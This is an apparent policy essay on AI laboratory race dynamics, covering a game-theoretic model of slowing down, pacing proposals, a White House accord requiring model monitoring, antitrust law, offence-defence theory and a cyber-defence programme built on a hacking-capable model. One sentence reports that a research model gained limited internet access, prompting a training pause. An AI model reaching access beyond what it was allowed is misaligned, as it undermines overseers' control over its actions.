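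If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers that chance to about 4%. A racing laboratory then accepts a month of delay if the delay removes 1.7% of the hazard, still about seven times the reduction required under a common rule. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, or the period lasts less than about 13 months, the importance of arriving early, however great, can't explain why the laboratories would spend half of their computing power on research.

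The 69-month case is hard to take literally because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so it would grow about 2,900-fold while almost none of it went to capability research. The rule that adds at most a year is closer to what a government might try, and it still lowers the risk from 75% to 47%.

### When one laboratory slows down alone

Gan then holds one laboratory back and lets the other two respond. Without restraint, all three would use 50% of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 75%.

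| Restrained laboratory's share | Each rival's response | Catastrophe risk with one restrained | Catastrophe risk if the rule binds all | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One laboratory's restraint slows the others a little in this scenario. With the careful laboratory having almost no chance of winning, each rival has about an even chance of the prize, and its expected value rises from 200 to 250. It therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe. A month's delay, by lowering its chance of winning, would reduce its expected value by 2.25% instead of 2.5%.

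By the same calculation, however, the two remaining laboratories would speed up if the prize were worth less than a company's ordinary value of 100. A careful laboratory therefore cannot assume that leaving the race will slow the others.

A fall from 75% to 57% is still large, and a laboratory that cared only about preventing a catastrophe might give up its business to achieve it. But much of the fall comes from removing most of the danger that the restrained laboratory itself would have created. Gan assumes that each laboratory contributes the same share of the hazard and that no other company hires the restrained laboratory's staff or buys its chips. If less careful rivals took over those resources, as Karnofsky expects, the benefit would be smaller.

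In Gan's model, each laboratory also chooses one speed for the whole period, so none can offer to slow down if the others do and speed up again if they don't. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do this, which is why one firm's restraint can matter so much more in their model. Together, the two models suggest that an offer to slow down that rivals can observe, and that lapses if they ignore it, is better than a promise to slow down whatever happens.

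### Publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication of capability findings removes the motive to race for two reasons.

Any discovery advances all three laboratories by the same amount, so none can get ahead and each still has a one in three chance of the prize. The 2.5% loss from delay disappears.

Each laboratory also takes account of all the danger its work creates. When the three laboratories work separately, extra research by one brings its own arrival forward by the full amount but adds only a third as much hazard as the same increase by all three would. When they share everything, one laboratory's extra research moves the common frontier only a third as far as an increase by all three, so it gets a third of the benefit of arriving earlier and adds a third of the hazard. A month of delay is then worth accepting if it removes 0.25% of the hazard, just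 as under a common rule.

Gan notes that real publication falls short of this in three ways:

- **Lags** give the publisher a head start. If a laboratory published three months late, its chance of the prize would rise from 33% to about 39%, so it would again have a reason to speed up.
- **Private research** lets a laboratory get ahead with whatever it does not publish. Each has an incentive to share its less valuable findings and keep the best.
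- **Foreign rivals** can use the findings without publishing their own. The model leaves them out, and a rule that only domestic laboratories could read the findings would be hard to enforce.

A single laboratory also cannot bring about this result. If it publishes everything while its rivals publish nothing, it loses its lead, because they have its findings as well as their own, and they still have a motive to race. Even if all three published, the result depends on the assumption that they would then do very little capability research. Investors who paid for the chips hoping to win the prize might not accept that.

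### The proposal to pace and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies and governments improve AI more slowly. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argued that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

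*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that other leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quickly joined Amodei in calling for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

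Amodei wants coordination that would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. That is harder to get others to accept than Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the leader lets the follower catch up. A limit that slows every company equally preserves their ranking, so those behind have less reason to agree to it.

In November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also described a way for one company to influence others that neither model includes. When people choose Anthropic over a competitor because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the competitor why. He says rivals then become much more interested in the practice. This could spread practices such as outside testing or better safeguards, but a slower pace of research seems less likely to attract ambitious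 recruits. Amodei accepts that this influence works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of checks: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it "a start".

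The accord is voluntary and lets each company choose its speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Its audits could still make companies take more care. Gan tests a much stronger safety requirement, under which every laboratory must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. The laboratories respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. The same safety share combined with a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

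Outside auditors could help more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because they could tell each company whether its rivals were secretly racing. But the accord does not require anyone to publish what the auditors find, and rivals learn nothing from results that stay inside the company.

### OpenAI's pauses and proposed limits

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

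There is no clear sign that rivals slowed down in response to OpenAI's pauses. That autumn, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with one of Anthropic's best models, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic was reportedly developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the companies may have done much of this work before OpenAI paused, and the pauses were too short to show much. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, 11 days of progress is less than half a point.

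The pauses are also a poor test of whether restraint spreads. OpenAI stopped to deal with its own problems and did not make further restraint depend on what its rivals did. It also kept selling products, and on 29 September, during the second pause, it announced a range of new ones, including a personal assistant. A rival watching OpenAI's releases would have seen no sign of a slowdown.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something closer to a common rule. According to The Next Web, they want laboratories to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold. It has an advantage over a limit on speed, because companies that are behind could catch up while the leader waited.

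Such a limit needs a measure of capability that every company accepts. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan objected that perplexity missed much of what makes models capable, was easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1, which owed almost nothing to pretraining, supports the first objection. A company that reached a perplexity limit could keep making its models stronger in ways that the limit did not count.

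Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection would hold whoever made it. The exchange also did some good, because two leading rivals each published figures they had kept private.

### Antitrust law

American law makes it easier for a company to slow down alone than to agree on a slowdown with its competitors. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition.

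*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says that a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available. But a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the clearest examples of what antitrust law was meant to prevent. A separate law protects many joint research projects by guaranteeing that courts will weigh their benefits, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. In December 2024 the government also withdrew its general guidelines on how competitors may work together.

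Even uncertainty about the law can discourage cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety in 2025, but only models they had already released. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason for this limit, and reports that Anthropic had asked for official guidance on safety cooperation in 2024.

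On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his proposal, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

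A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement. The same should be true of two companies that each slow down after watching the other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But companies can hardly establish that kind of restraint without saying publicly what they will do and under what conditions, and the lawsuit treats public statements as evidence of an agreement. The threat of such suits could therefore discourage the conditional offers most likely to slow a rival.

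Felstead suggests that Congress allow pauses tied to specific dangers, with time limits and outside review. Regulators could act sooner by issuing new guidelines or reviewing a particular plan in advance. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. They have some reason for caution, since an exemption that let the largest AI companies agree on how fast to improve their products could also protect them from smaller competitors.

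A law that limited every company's speed would avoid the problem, because companies that obeyed it would not need an agreement with one another. But it would not bind laboratories in China. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help after an accident, but neither government could use it to learn how fast the other's laboratories were moving.

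## Whether new capabilities favour attack or defence

A laboratory that cannot slow its rivals still has to judge how much their progress threatens it. A rival becomes more dangerous when it gets better at attacking, but usually not when it only gets better at protecting itself. Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether a state can tell if another is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

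### Jervis's four cases

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Jervis separated two ways that attack can have the advantage. The first is that a state needs more than a dollar of defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attack, which encourages arms races. The second is that a state does better to strike first with the forces it has than to wait, which can turn a crisis into a war.

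Mistaken beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can be as dangerous as the actual balance between them. Before the First World War, European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected attack to win again, so they armed heavily and hurried to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis wrote that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

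Nuclear missiles show why it matters whether offensive and defensive preparations look alike. Land-based missiles could be used to retaliate against cities or to destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so each side had reason to fear the other's. Submarine-based missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were of little use against other submarines. Each side could therefore build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

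| Case | What Jervis expected | What it implies for strengthening a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage, and preparations look alike** | Arms races and pressure to strike first | Very risky, since even a peaceful rival will prepare to attack |
| **Defence has the advantage, but preparations look alike** | Some mistrust, though both sides can be secure | Usually tolerable, since a little more defence offsets the rival's gain |
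| **Attack has the advantage, but preparations look different** | Possible aggression, with some warning | Acceptable for help that is clearly defensive |
| **Defence has the advantage, and preparations look different** | Lasting stability | Little danger |

The balance also gives a rough estimate of the relative-gains weight, *w*. The estimate is the share of the rival's gain that goes into attack, multiplied by the units of defence needed to offset each unit of attack. If the rival gains 6 and puts half into attack, and 0.2 units of defence offset one unit of attack, the laboratory has to put 0.6 into defence, and *w* is 0.1. If offsetting one unit of attack takes 4 units of defence, the laboratory has to put in 12, more than the 10 it gained from its own discovery, and *w* is 2. As in Powell's model, the weight comes from the situation. A laboratory that cannot see what the rival is preparing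 may also have to assume that all 6 will go into attack, which doubles both weights.

A larger advantage for attack may not always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence has a strong advantage, but do worse when attack has a moderate advantage than when it has a large one. With a moderate advantage, states must arm heavily to deter attacks, and any wars are large. With a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller. Even a short war could do enormous damage, though, if the attacker has a destructive enough weapon.

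### Capabilities as attack and safety as defence

*Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* applies Jervis's four cases to AI laboratories, treating capabilities as attack and safety as defence. Capabilities have the advantage if organisations gain strategically by investing disproportionately in them. The cases also depend on whether outsiders can tell which of the two an organisation is investing in, which may be hard if both require similar experiments. The paper argues that AI is in the most dangerous case, where capabilities have the advantage and outsiders cannot tell the difference.

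The author also calls the analogy weak and doubts that it offers a valuable strategic insight. It is hard to see how real safety would bring an advantage, because recruits, partners and public support may go to an organisation that only seems safe. Another problem is that a trench protects only the army inside it, while safety research can reduce a hazard that threatens every laboratory. Capabilities also include defensive abilities, such as repairing software.

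A laboratory would have less reason to race if it could confirm that its rival was mostly doing safety work, but this is difficult because safety research and capabilities research are similar.

### How the balance changes with investment

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the same technology can favour attack at first and defence later simply because both sides invest more. Earlier scholars had often described the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack needed to overcome one dollar of defence.

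Suppose that a program contains 100 undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender search separately, and the attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds 10, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's 10, which leaves 9. In general,

usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the defender repairs everything it finds. The last two columns of the table extend their formula to defenders who repair only some of what they find.

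| Flaws each side finds | Usable if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable if it repairs 80% | Usable if it repairs half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| **25** | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| **50** | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| **75** | 19 | 30 | 47 |
| **100** | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, more searching by both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that. A tool that raises the share each side finds from 25 to 50 percent therefore makes the program less safe, while one that raises it from 50 to 100 percent makes the program completely safe. But if the defender repairs no more than half of the flaws it finds, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker.

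The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender that can repair them first. But AI now writes a lot of code, and some of it will have new flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line that an attacker can break through, but a large enough one leaves none. Missile defence is probably an exception. If an attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender fires two interceptors at each, with a 50% chance that any one interceptor hits, an average of 2.5 missiles get through. If both sides double their numbers, the average rises to 5. The defender cannot stop every missile by firing more interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

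### Software and biology

Some critics think it is a mistake to speak of a single balance. The Course Correct, a blog, argues that the balance depends on who is fighting whom and what the attacker wants. In one of its invented examples, a country builds a wall to keep out an invader. The wall also stops disease from spreading back across the border, so a different enemy, a neighbour that had feared infecting its own people, can now attack the country with biological weapons.

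Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) also argue, in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, that the same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. They think attackers often have a natural advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

Biology is the most worrying contrast with software. Amodei has written that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he thinks future technology could shift the balance toward defence. A software company can send a correction to every user within hours, but protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, and much of the world waited far longer.

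Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, and their result for software may not carry over. A program has a limited number of flaws, but there are too many possible pathogens for defenders to counter one by one. They would need protection that works against many at once, such as cleaner indoor air. Until they have it, an AI laboratory should give more weight to a rival's gain in designing pathogens than to an equal gain in finding software flaws.

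### Mythos Preview and HAWK

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly.

A hacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the evidence on both skills. On a scale that combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 or 3 months ahead.

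The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the model was no better than others at finding flaws.

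The clearest advance was therefore in the skill that attackers need most. That skill also helps defenders, because showing that a flaw can be exploited helps to prove that it is real. But only one of the tests that Epoch AI combined into its scale was explicitly about defence, so the scale provides little evidence about whether defence improved as much as attack.

An attack on HAWK shows how much timing matters. HAWK was a method for signing digital messages, designed to withstand quantum computers, and a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

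HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery protected people who might otherwise have relied on it. If someone had made the same discovery ten years later and kept it secret, it could have exposed many of those people.

### What defenders have repaired

Defenders found many software flaws at first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

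Patching was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

By November the number of possible flaws had reached 37,966. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this figure against Anthropic's own dashboard and found it too low, because maintainers had published repairs for 629. That was about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

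In the model of software flaws, with a repair rate that low, more searching by both sides would help attackers. The comparison is a little unfair to Glasswing, because many of the reports were recent and the figures exclude what companies fix in their own products. In May Anthropic said that business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an ordinary Claude model. They could work faster because they were repairing their own code.

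Some of the reports were also poor. Outside firms had checked only about 17% of the findings, and had confirmed 94.2% of those. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl decided that 19 of 34 reports the project had published from a later batch were not security flaws.

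Checking findings before sending them seems to help, though it means sending fewer. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks every finding first, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

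VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubted that the rest were very dangerous. That may be right, but the figure is hard to interpret, partly because defenders may have repaired some of the flaws before attackers could exploit them. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also reports that attackers concentrate on a small share of all known flaws. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has an interest in the debate too.

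Another approach is to prove that software is free of a whole class of flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. A computer can check each proof. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, similar work on the core of one operating system, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

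If a proof shows that software has no flaws of a certain kind, defenders don't have to race attackers to find them one at a time. But the proof covers only what it states. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, for inputs up to a set size. It does not rule out other mistakes, and it cannot protect a company whose employee gives away a password.

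### How long a head start has to be

Glasswing gives defenders a capability before it spreads, which is a form of differential technological development. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls it a "differential access program". This works only if the head start is longer than the time needed to find and check flaws, write patches and get people to install them.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot published the weights of one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, so Glasswing's first partners had a head start of about 211 days.

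The head start was long enough to repair a single flaw. Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Users then have to install the patch. Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). If users take that long to install a patch, the two steps take 101 days. That left defenders 110 days, until late July, to find, check and report a flaw. Even on this timetable, half of the installations would be unfinished when the head start ended, because 87 days is a median.

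The head start was much too short for the number of flaws. Outside firms had checked 6,376 findings by November, leaving 31,590. If they did all of that checking in the seven months after the April launch, the rest would take almost three more years at the same rate. Anthropic has since let maintainers ask for unchecked reports, which saves Anthropic time but leaves the maintainers to do the checking.

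Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Organisations that take three months to install a repair are therefore in danger well before they finish, even if attackers have no new AI. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*), so most of the harm AI could do by speeding up attackers may still be to come.

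Glasswing is also weaker evidence for building at the frontier than it may seem. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, another company might have reached the same level around November. If that company had also restricted its model, and open-weight models had followed after the usual lag of several months, defenders would have had a similar head start at a later date. By moving early, Anthropic ensured that the first developer to reach this level was willing to hold its model back, but it did not necessarily give defenders more time and may have brought the danger forward.

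Faster repair would help whoever is in the lead. If repairs took 10 days to install instead of 87, defenders would gain as much time as if the leader had extended its lead by 77 days. Laboratories can contribute by writing and testing repairs as well as reporting flaws. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

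### Who gets no head start

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, to Glasswing's original 50 partners. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to such tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners are at most about 0.1% of that number.

Many of the others benefit indirectly because they use software that the partners repair. These repairs do not help a hospital with old equipment whose maker no longer issues updates, a company that wrote its own software, or a small organisation with nobody to install them. Most of them will face attackers with the new capability before they have used it themselves.

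A rival government may also see the programme as a threat. Anthropic said in May that it would expand Glasswing with the help of "US and allied governments". A government outside that group cannot easily tell whether its rivals are using the model to repair their own software or to prepare attacks. This is the problem Jervis described, in which preparations for defence and attack look alike. Repaired open-source software is much easier to share with a rival than the model is, because it makes the rival harder to attack without making it better at attacking.
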